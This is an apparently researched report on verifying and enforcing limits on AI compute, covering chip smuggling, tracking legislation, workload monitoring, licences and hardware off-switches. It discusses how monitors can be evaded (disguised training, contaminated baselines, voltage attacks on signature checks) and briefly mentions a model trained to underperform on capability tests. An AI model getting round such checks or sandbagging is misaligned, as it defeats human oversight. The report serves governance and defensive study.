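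The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Infobae (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and that the company says it complies with export law. Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair* reports that Singapore found insufficient evidence of an offence by a former Megaspeed executive at the centre of the affair, though its wider investigation continues.

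Nvidia told *MIT Technology Review* in October that the authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion compared with the capacity China already has. That would be roughly right if both big cases collapsed, because the remaining allegations cover about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 2–3% of what China bought legally or made itself. With the two cases included, the share is about a quarter.

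Customs data also count against Nvidia's claim. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

Fakti's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* describes another kind of trace, which the researcher Will Depue found in November 2026. Before training, a program fills a model with pseudorandom numbers, and their arrangement depends on the chip that generates them. Some of this pattern survives training. Depue found the pattern of Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation that American rules bar from China, in the published weights of six Chinese models. For one model, he reproduced 445 rows of numbers exactly on a Blackwell chip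 but could not on an H100. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware.

This is strong evidence about which chips the companies used, but not about where the chips were, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting supplies two fifths of China's AI compute. Developers who know about the method could also generate the starting numbers on a different chip, or keep their weights secret.

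### The Chip Security Act

On 15 May 2025, eight US House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that July, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a feasibility study before any legislation. The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, shortly after the Super Micro charges. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

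The Chip Security Act gained momentum in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over the Megaspeed affair and members of Congress sought to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. According to the reporter Maggie Eastland, Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include the Act in that bill, giving the last approval needed from lawmakers for its inclusion. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law, but in early December congressional leaders had not yet released the bill's final text and Congress had not passed it.

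The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Either signals from the chip or periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. Eastland describes the version for the defence bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure. If the Commerce Department chose the easiest option, it could comply with the law and still miss a competent smuggler.

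The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the story. Foster's word would be weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia had already built a tool that could identify which country a chip was in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

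The objection about security is harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory tracking would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that depend on the chips. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and such suspicion could reduce American companies' sales. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors. A chip that only signs random numbers gives an attacker little to exploit, and people outside the manufacturer could inspect the software that handles the exchange. But even if the signals are harmless, a database of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to a thief or a hostile army.

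The Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require chips to check for a licence before operating. The Act also applies only to chips sent to or within foreign countries. This is the larger gap for alignment, because the companies most likely to train a dangerous model have most of their hardware in the United States.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

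On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud is a company, such as Megaspeed, that specialises in renting out AI chips. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

A program that the customer installs on its servers reads data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an early version that estimated location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the tool works with three generations of chips but supports attestation, a message signed with the chip's secret key, only on the newest two. The oldest generation,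 which includes the H100, can't sign its messages this way, so Nvidia has to trust that the customer's software reports accurate data.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. If each is worth about 2.5 H100s, like the Blackwell chips in the smuggling estimates, that is 250,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 1% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. A company that plans to smuggle some of its chips could install the tool on the ones it keeps, so Nvidia would have to compare the number of chips reported with the number it sold and investigate any difference. Nvidia had both numbers for Megaspeed, but what happened to 50,000 processors is still in dispute.

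### Whether anyone can find a hidden data centre

If chips are missing from the records, investigators could look for the building that houses them, using satellite photographs or electricity companies' records of large power users.

According to Epoch AI, such searches get harder for sites below 100 megawatts. But at the efficiency of Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site would run about 118,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. As chips improve, the same run will need less electricity and a smaller building.

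A large power supply also doesn't prove that a site is for AI. There are tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could hide AI chips among ordinary servers, or divide them between several sites and train models across those sites. They think searches might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they would not rely on searches and expect whistleblowers to be more useful. A secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom may talk.

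Supply records are a better starting point, because even hidden chips had to be manufactured. If inspectors know how many chips the plants made and how many are at declared sites, the difference is the most that anyone can be hiding. This method works much better with manufacturers' records than with public ones. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips through trade documents, counting only shipments that named the chips. It found $13.4 million worth passing through South-East Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026). Prosecutors allege almost 200 times as much in the Super Micro case alone.

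### How many missing chips would be too many

Export controls can do some good even if many chips get past them, because each diverted chip costs the buyer more and arrives later. A limit on dangerous training, however, can fail because of one large enough group of chips.

Suppose inspectors have located 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The other 1% is 200,000. If one developer had them all and used them at half their peak speed:

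200,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5 = 10^20 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Inspectors would have to keep the developer's hidden stock below about 6,300 H100-equivalents, or 0.03% of the total, to make the same run take at least a year. No existing count is nearly that precise. The 90% range for smuggling into China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is nearly the capacity of Colossus 2. Inspectors would also have to find out which of the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents not in operation were in transit, in storage or broken.

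The task is easier than it looks from these numbers, partly because missing chips rarely belong to one owner. Some Chinese buyers order 200 or 300 at a time, and a thousand such buyers could not easily train a model together. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large diversions like the one alleged at Super Micro. They can also miss more chips if a dangerous model takes more compute to train. At 10^28 FLOP, training would take the hidden 200,000 chips more than three years, so locating 99% of the world's chips might be good enough. At 10^25 FLOP, it would take them a little over a day.

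## Checking what the chips are used for

The same chips can run a model for customers or train a forbidden one, so an inspector who knows that a chip is in a registered data centre still doesn't know which it is doing. Workload verification means checking what chips are used for, ideally without learning the owner's secrets. Avellar treats this as a separate task from checking where exported chips are or who has them. Workload verification matters even more for alignment, because researchers would want existing models to keep running during a halt on new training.

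In most proposals, the owner declares what the chips did and an inspector checks the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides this check into two parts. The inspector has to confirm both that the declared work happened as described and that the chips did nothing else. Without the second part, an owner could accurately declare a month's inference while using half the chips for something undeclared.

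*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which detects forbidden work while it is running, from audits, which detect false declarations afterwards. An audit can lead to punishment for the developer, but by then the model exists and someone may have copied its weights.

### How training differs from inference

Inference only passes data forward through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Chips that train one model together must also keep exchanging their proposed changes to the weights, called gradients.

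An inspector can measure some effects of these extra steps without reading the model. Gradients can be as large as the model, so training causes far more traffic between groups of chips than inference does. Training also takes more memory, because the chips hold gradients and other running totals beside the weights. A large training run occupies the same chips for days or weeks and repeats one cycle, so its power use rises and falls at regular intervals. Inference depends on when customers send requests, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models its power use as having no characteristic frequency.

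Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. If it takes 80% of a run's compute, most of the chips will appear to be generating ordinary text, and an inspector who counts only the visible training will underestimate the run's compute by a factor of five.

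Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects the distinction between training and inference to become less useful, because developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer at inference. Some inference might also need restricting, such as running AI systems to do capabilities research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning all prompts and outputs for such work. But inference needs relatively few chips, so the scan would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

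### What power and other readings reveal

Telling training from inference is fairly easy when the chips' operator cooperates. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current sensor on a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The weight update was particularly easy to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip using readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use.

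Because an owner who wants to hide training will disguise it, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving a program to detect training despite them. The program averaged 92% accuracy on kinds of disguise not used to develop it, but its accuracy on the hardest kinds ranged from 43% to 87%. The readings it uses come from the owner's chips, so the method also needs hardware that prevents the owner from falsifying them.

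In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried the reverse approach, in which the inspector first records the permitted work and then flags anything that differs from it. Anyone hiding training must then make it resemble one particular kind of declared work, which is harder than making it not look like training. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

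The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the recording is incomplete, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, though the inspector then at least knows that something is wrong. An owner who contaminates the recording can make the monitor miss training without any visible sign. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every contaminated recording.

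One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raise them together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips running in sync. That seems sensible, but none of these three experiments used more than eight chips at once.

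Inspectors might instead measure electricity use to estimate the total amount of computation and compare it with the declaration. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. The amount can be large because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the voltage and the numbers themselves. In the worst case on Nvidia A100 chips, the hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector repeat the declared work.

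Even 5.9% is a lot at a large site. If the figure held for Colossus 2, the largest data centre:

1,475,000 H100-equivalents × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.059 ≈ 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ (8.7 × 10^19 FLOP per second) ≈ 1.15 × 10^6 seconds, or about 13 days

This is an upper bound, and a real developer might not manage to hide so much. But it means that power meters alone aren't enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP at a site of this size.

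### Repeating part of the work

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors check a training run by repeating small pieces of it. As Ansari describes the scheme and the earlier work behind it, it goes roughly like this:

1. While a chip trains, its built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights.
2. The software computes a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that would change if any weight changed, and stores it or sends it to a server the inspector trusts.
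3. The developer declares how it trained the model, including the data and the snapshots. Inspectors compare this account with the records of a random sample of chips.
4. On computers that both sides trust, inspectors start from one snapshot, repeat the declared training up to the next and see whether the results match.

The hashes stop the developer from changing the snapshots later, and they reveal almost nothing about the model. If inspectors repeat 10 segments out of 1,000, the check takes about 1% of the original compute.

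A match shows that the declared method leads from one snapshot to the next. It doesn't prove that the developer used that method, because they might construct a false history that passes. Baker and colleagues list further tests to make this harder. The developer could be required to start from random weights and use the data in a random order, which leaves less room to steer training towards a result prepared in advance. Inspectors could also check whether each snapshot has memorised the data used just before it was saved, as a genuine one should.

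Reinforcement learning is also hard to check this way, because the model writes its own data during training and so nobody can put the data in a random order beforehand. Inspectors would have to examine how the model produced the data, and that method is less developed. Even for ordinary training, nobody has proved that the tests exclude every false history. Honest repetitions of the same training run can also differ slightly because of random behaviour in the hardware, although in the few experiments so far these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

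Inference is easier to repeat. An inspector picks past requests at random, runs them through the declared model and compares the new answers with the originals. Baker and colleagues think developers can control the hardware's randomness during inference with little overhead, so the answers can match closely. If a different model gave the original answer, the inspector should see a mismatch.

A fairly small sample is enough. Suppose 1% of the pieces of work are illicit and the inspector checks 500 at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a legitimate piece, so the chance of missing all the illicit work is:

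0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%

This holds whether the data centre produced a million answers or a trillion. Rarer cheating takes more checks to detect. If 0.1% of the work is illicit, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding some of it.

At half its peak speed, 1% of Colossus 2 would take about 157 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and 0.1% would take more than four years. An inspector who samples every few weeks and can reliably find cheating that uses 1% of the chips therefore has a good chance of stopping such a run before it ends.

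The calculation assumes that the list the inspector samples from includes all the work. A developer with a secret training run will leave it off, and no number of checks on the remaining entries will find it. Sampling therefore needs a complete record that the owner can't edit.

### Making a complete record

The chips themselves could produce this record. A feature called secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software could issue a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model, and sign it with the chip's secret key. If the owner can't switch the software off, every job will be recorded. Related features can run a test on a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

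This method gives the most direct view of the work, but it is reliable only if the chip is secure. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. Owners usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari points out that the existing features are better suited to checking single chips than to checking training runs that span thousands.

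With a separate recording device, inspectors don't have to trust the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device copies all traffic in both directions, hashes it and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The owner must then produce the matching data and show, in a secure facility, that running the declared work on the recorded inputs gives the recorded outputs. The owner can also monitor everything the inspector receives, to make sure no secrets leak.

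Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A device at the boundary is meant to stop the results of training a secret model from getting out, but it doesn't prevent the training. It would be a serious obstacle for a company that wants to sell the model, but would give much less protection if the model itself misbehaves during training or testing.

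Devices between the chips could monitor the training itself. But the traffic through each device would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the devices could keep only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to use such samples to reliably reconstruct what a cluster was doing. Recording all communication between individual chips would also require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced components.

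### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest a method that needs no access to code or data. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a group would have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to everything else, with enough bandwidth for text but not for gradients.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each update requires a group to send two bytes per weight, and the slow link carries 100 megabytes per second:

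10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes per update

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ (10^8 bytes per second) = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

A training run with 10,000 updates would take more than six years. Inference would be unaffected, because if each of the 128 chips wrote 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, and each token took about 200 bytes to send, including overhead, the group would send only 26 megabytes per second. One group of H100s working alone would need about 50 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

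The bandwidth limit also slows reinforcement learning, because the groups of chips that generate the attempts need new weights from time to time. This is an advantage over methods that try to recognise training by its appearance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, lists bandwidth limits as a possible check, along with limits on chip speed and memory.

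The main threat to this approach is training methods that need less communication. Ansari cites research that reduces the traffic about a hundredfold, which would shorten the six years to 23 days. Inspectors could respond by making the link slower, because the text itself would need only about half a megabyte per second if the packaging were added outside the group. Images and long documents need more. Inspectors therefore have some room to adjust, but they would have to keep up with research on training.

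### When these methods could be ready

Three broad reports agree that most technical methods are not yet ready for use against a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: features in the chips, network recorders, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to detect violations by itself, so a cheater would have to evade all six. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) examines which kinds of agreement states could verify. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms from deployable to speculative.

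| Report | Available soonest | Still to develop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Secure chip features, network recorders, sensors and ways to analyse their data | No overall estimate |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources, but not rules on data-centre computation | Purpose-built devices and a data centre that both sides have verified | Rules verifiable after five years of serious effort |
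| Ansari | Cloud companies' records, physical inspections, rough power monitoring | Operation counters on chips, proof of training, signed reports secure against states | 1.5 to 4 years of development, then 4 years of deployment |

Ansari's total of 5.5 to 8 years is the longest, mainly because it covers features built into new chips, which must then replace old ones. Harack and colleagues rely more on devices that operators install in data centres. Their estimate is also meant to hold under pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and training spread over many sites. The add-on security processor proposed for location checks might be ready sooner, because engineers could fit it to existing chips.

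Jack Clark thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. On that timeline, features that require a new generation of chips will probably come too late. Add-on devices are more likely to be ready in time, but only if someone funds them soon. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading family of such devices, about the price of 140 H100s, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general.

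Whistleblower programmes could start much earlier than the technical methods. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might have noticed and reported a secret project. This protection weakens as AI systems take over research and fewer people need to know about a training run. A government could also restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched staff. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful while the technical methods are still being developed, which is also when inspectors have the fewest alternatives.

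### Tamper-evident hardware

When an inspector leaves a device in someone else's data centre, the host can attack it. A tamper-proof device would withstand any attack, while a tamper-evident device may fail but will show traces of the attack that an inspector can find. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard because of who the attackers are.

Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly attack software, and existing protections can make that more expensive than obeying. Well-funded groups outside government could manage some physical attacks. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, so no one can credibly promise that hardware will always resist them. But they would have to alter chips one at a time, and a frontier training run needs thousands. On this view, protections only need to stop a state from altering that many without leaving evidence.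 The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses seals, cameras and inspections to detect whether anyone has diverted nuclear material.

Sampling also helps here. If a state has altered 1% of the chips at a site and inspectors examine 500 at random, they have a 99.3% chance of examining at least one altered chip. They still have to recognise the alteration and arrive in time. Colossus 2, using all its chips, could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 38 hours, so a monthly inspection might find the evidence weeks after the model was complete. Tamper evidence therefore works best against a government that expects serious consequences even if inspectors discover the tampering late.

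Comparing sampled chips with one another works poorly if the flaw was there from the start. A state that secretly changed a chip's design or manufacture could put the same weakness into an entire production run, so no chip in the sample would look different from the others. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. Inspectors would need to compare finished chips with a design they had already examined, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

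### Switching the chips off

If governments need a limit before any of this is ready, they can require owners to switch chips off and let inspectors watch. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace missing technology. If a chip has no power, inspectors don't have to work out whether it is being used for training or inference. A meter on the power supply shows whether the equipment is running, and seals and cameras show whether anyone has reconnected it. The owner's staff can switch the chips off by hand, so this doesn't require the remote off-switches that some engineers want to build into chips.

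Baker and colleagues would use pauses more narrowly, temporarily stopping a cluster in response to suspicious findings. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, investigate and perhaps demand more intrusive checks. Such a pause affects one site for a limited time, so it is much easier to accept than a general shutdown.

A general shutdown would be expensive. If 100,000 H100s cost $30,000 each and last five years, leaving them idle wastes about $1.6 million a day in hardware alone. At the same prices, idling Colossus 2 would waste about $24 million a day. The owners would also lose their revenue, and customers would lose services that may be unrelated to frontier AI.

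Alignment researchers would also lose the help of AI systems. Inspectors could preserve some of that help by leaving a few clusters on for safety research and concentrating their staff and equipment there.

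## Licences, throttles and off-switches

Inspectors can watch an owner switch off chips only at sites they know about and are allowed to enter. Some engineers therefore want to build a shutdown mechanism into each chip, so that smuggled chips could be stopped too.

People use "off-switch" for three different powers. An authority can withhold the permission a chip needs to keep running, or it can slow the chip down without stopping it. Someone can also cut the chip off entirely, for example by opening a circuit breaker or burning out part of its circuitry.

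The simplest design would be a chip that stops when it receives a command over the internet. But an unwilling owner can block the command, because the owner controls what reaches the chip, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Most designs therefore make the chip stop by itself unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run.

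### Licences that expire

A renewable licence works much like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. The chip generates a random number that it has never used before, and the owner's computers pass this number to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key and returns it as a licence for a set amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has built in, and adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
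4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

An owner can't reuse an old licence because it carries an old number. The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so an owner who reads it out of the chip still can't forge a licence. The exchange doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner could carry the numbers and licences in and out on a storage device.

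Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that manufacturers could deliver as firmware, the low-level code that controls a chip. In this version the authority issues numbered licences in advance, and the chip rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one it used. Each licence allows a certain number of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. Petrie's example allows 10^15. An Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second, so this licence would last about eight days:

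10^15 cycles ÷ (1.41 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 7.1 × 10^5 seconds, or 8.2 days

Firmware's main attraction is that it could reach chips already in use. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features, which check that firmware comes from the manufacturer and can block a return to an older version. Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, with deployment within a year. But Petrie based the design on public documents and did not test it on a chip.

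Owners would also have to install the update. A government could compel them, or Nvidia could make installation a condition of the warranty or future purchases. Large cloud companies would probably comply but smugglers would not, so firmware licences would mostly bind owners who are already fairly willing to obey.

An owner could get around such a licence in several ways. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack that disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, which can let unapproved firmware through. An owner could also save up licences issued in advance and use them after the authority stops issuing new ones. If the authority's private key leaked, anyone who had it could write licences for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge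 a licence.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licensing scheme in which a chip could either shut down or keep running at reduced capacity once its licence expires.

According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Foster's planned bill would make such licences compulsory for advanced processors. Foster has wanted something similar since at least May 2025, when he proposed that chips without the proper export licence should not start up. Tom's Hardware judged that blocking start-up would be technically much harder than locating a chip. Foster has not yet introduced the bill, so it is unclear whether it will cover chips in American data centres, which matter most for slowing frontier training.

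Nvidia opposes building such controls into chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as arguing that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, and that kill switches would give hackers a way into the chip. The objection to secrecy doesn't apply to a licence check whose design anyone can inspect, but hackers would still be a risk, because someone who stole the signing key or disabled the licensing service would gain power over every chip that depends on it. Deciding who should hold the key is therefore a political question as well as a technical one.

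### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker who defeats a firmware licence's single signature check unlocks the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate locks into each new chip. Every lock generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

Each lock also performs a small but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data within the chip. If a lock's allowance runs out, it stops doing that task and the chip's results become useless. Cutting out the locks would have the same effect, so an attacker can't bypass them that way.

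The locks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 locks × 40,000 transistors = 4 × 10^8 transistors

4 × 10^8 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.5% of the chip

Suppose an attacker can defeat any one lock with 99.9% reliability, and has to defeat all 10,000 to use the chip. The chance of success is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. A flaw in the shared design, a weakness in the cryptography or a stolen signing key could open all the locks at once. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of lock on the same chip, including some that use no cryptography and instead compare the licence with a large stored secret. Different batches of chips could also have different signing keys.

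Having many locks is also a problem for honest owners, because a fault in them could stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't immediately shut down a data centre. But if the authority lost all copies of its signing keys, every chip would stop permanently once its allowance ran out.

Nobody has built this chip. Petrie's evidence consists of transistor counts and an analysis of possible attacks. A chip designer such as Nvidia would also have to cooperate. The proposed locks can't distinguish training from inference, so an authority that used them to stop a training run would also stop the alignment researchers' models on the same chips.

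### Slowing chips down

A complete shutdown is hard to justify when nobody is sure that anything is wrong. Ma and Forzani (2026) propose a milder response for such cases in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. Their group at Princeton University looked for parts of a running chip that could be restricted to slow a language model without crippling other programs.

They simulated an A100 in software and tested two phases of inference separately. A model first reads the user's prompt, which mostly requires calculation, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which mostly requires fetching data from memory. The researchers restricted four features of the chip's fast internal memory to an eighth of their normal capacity or speed:

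| Restricted feature | Loss of speed when reading | Loss of speed when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Response time of the shared cache | 3% | 80% |
| Data rate of the shared cache | 66% | 19% |
| Access to memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

No single restriction slows both phases much, so a practical throttle would need at least two. They would be cheap to add. The costliest needs about 10,700 extra one-bit storage cells, a trivial number on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. They also act quickly. The slowest took 80,000 clock cycles to settle, which at the A100's speed is about 57 millionths of a second. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip.)

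Most of the six ordinary programs, which included scientific and graphics software, lost much less speed than the language model. One physics simulation was an exception because it relies on the same memory inside the cores. Switching off some of the cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

The experiment did not include training, which most proposals to buy time would restrict. Training involves large calculations like those for reading a prompt, so the same restrictions might work. But a slowdown of 80% would only make a training run take five times as long. On Colossus 2, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about eight days instead of 38 hours, and an owner with five times as many chips could make up the difference.

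Throttling seems more useful for gaining hours or days to investigate suspicious behaviour. But Ma and Forzani don't say how anyone would detect that behaviour or who would trigger the throttle. They also assume that an attacker can't alter the chip's circuits, which is reasonable for an AI system with only software access but not for a hostile state.

### Rules that the chip enforces

In work commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose a more selective kind of control, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor, through which all data entering or leaving must pass. This guarantee processor could report what the chip does or block work that breaks a rule.

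To enforce a compute limit, each guarantee processor would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The next chip would add its own computation to the total and pass the receipt on. The processor would block any step that would take a model's total above the limit. The count could cover thousands of chips without revealing the model to anyone.

With such a rule, governments could stop new frontier training while existing models kept running. They could also require a licence only for large training runs, or make chips test a model regularly and stop training it if it became too capable. The tests are the weakest part, because a developer might train a model to underperform on them. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. The processor also can't detect how people will use a result. A program that looks for security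 flaws runs the same computations whether its user intends to repair or exploit them.

The enclosure has to be stronger than the tamper-evident devices that would suffice for checking past work. Petrie and Aarne explain that a state could openly remove the guarantee processor and continue training, since breaking the seal would not stop the chips from working. They therefore want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when somebody breaks in, perhaps by blowing many microscopic fuses. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

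The rules themselves could expire, for example every three months. An owner who didn't install the updated rules would then lose use of the chip, or keep only a permanent set of basic rights, such as using chips in small groups. Several governments might have to sign each update. This would limit what any one of them could do to owners, but could leave everyone with outdated rules if the governments disagreed.

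Little of this exists yet. In August 2024 Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that work had begun on a demonstration device made from standard parts for under $5,000 a unit. Most of that cost was the AI processor, and the device was not meant to be fully secure. In their 2025 reports they were still confident that some version is feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules could be. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely for features that manufacturers have to design into the chips.

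### How fast new features would spread

Features in new chips do nothing about the chips already sold, but sales are growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small share of the total. World sales of AI compute have recently doubled about every nine months. If this continues, the total ever sold will grow at the same rate, and over two years it will multiply by:

2^(24/9) ≈ 6.35

Today's chips would then make up about 16% of the total (1/6.35), and chips sold in the next two years would make up the other 84%. Even if sales stayed at today's level, the newer chips would still make up about 65%.

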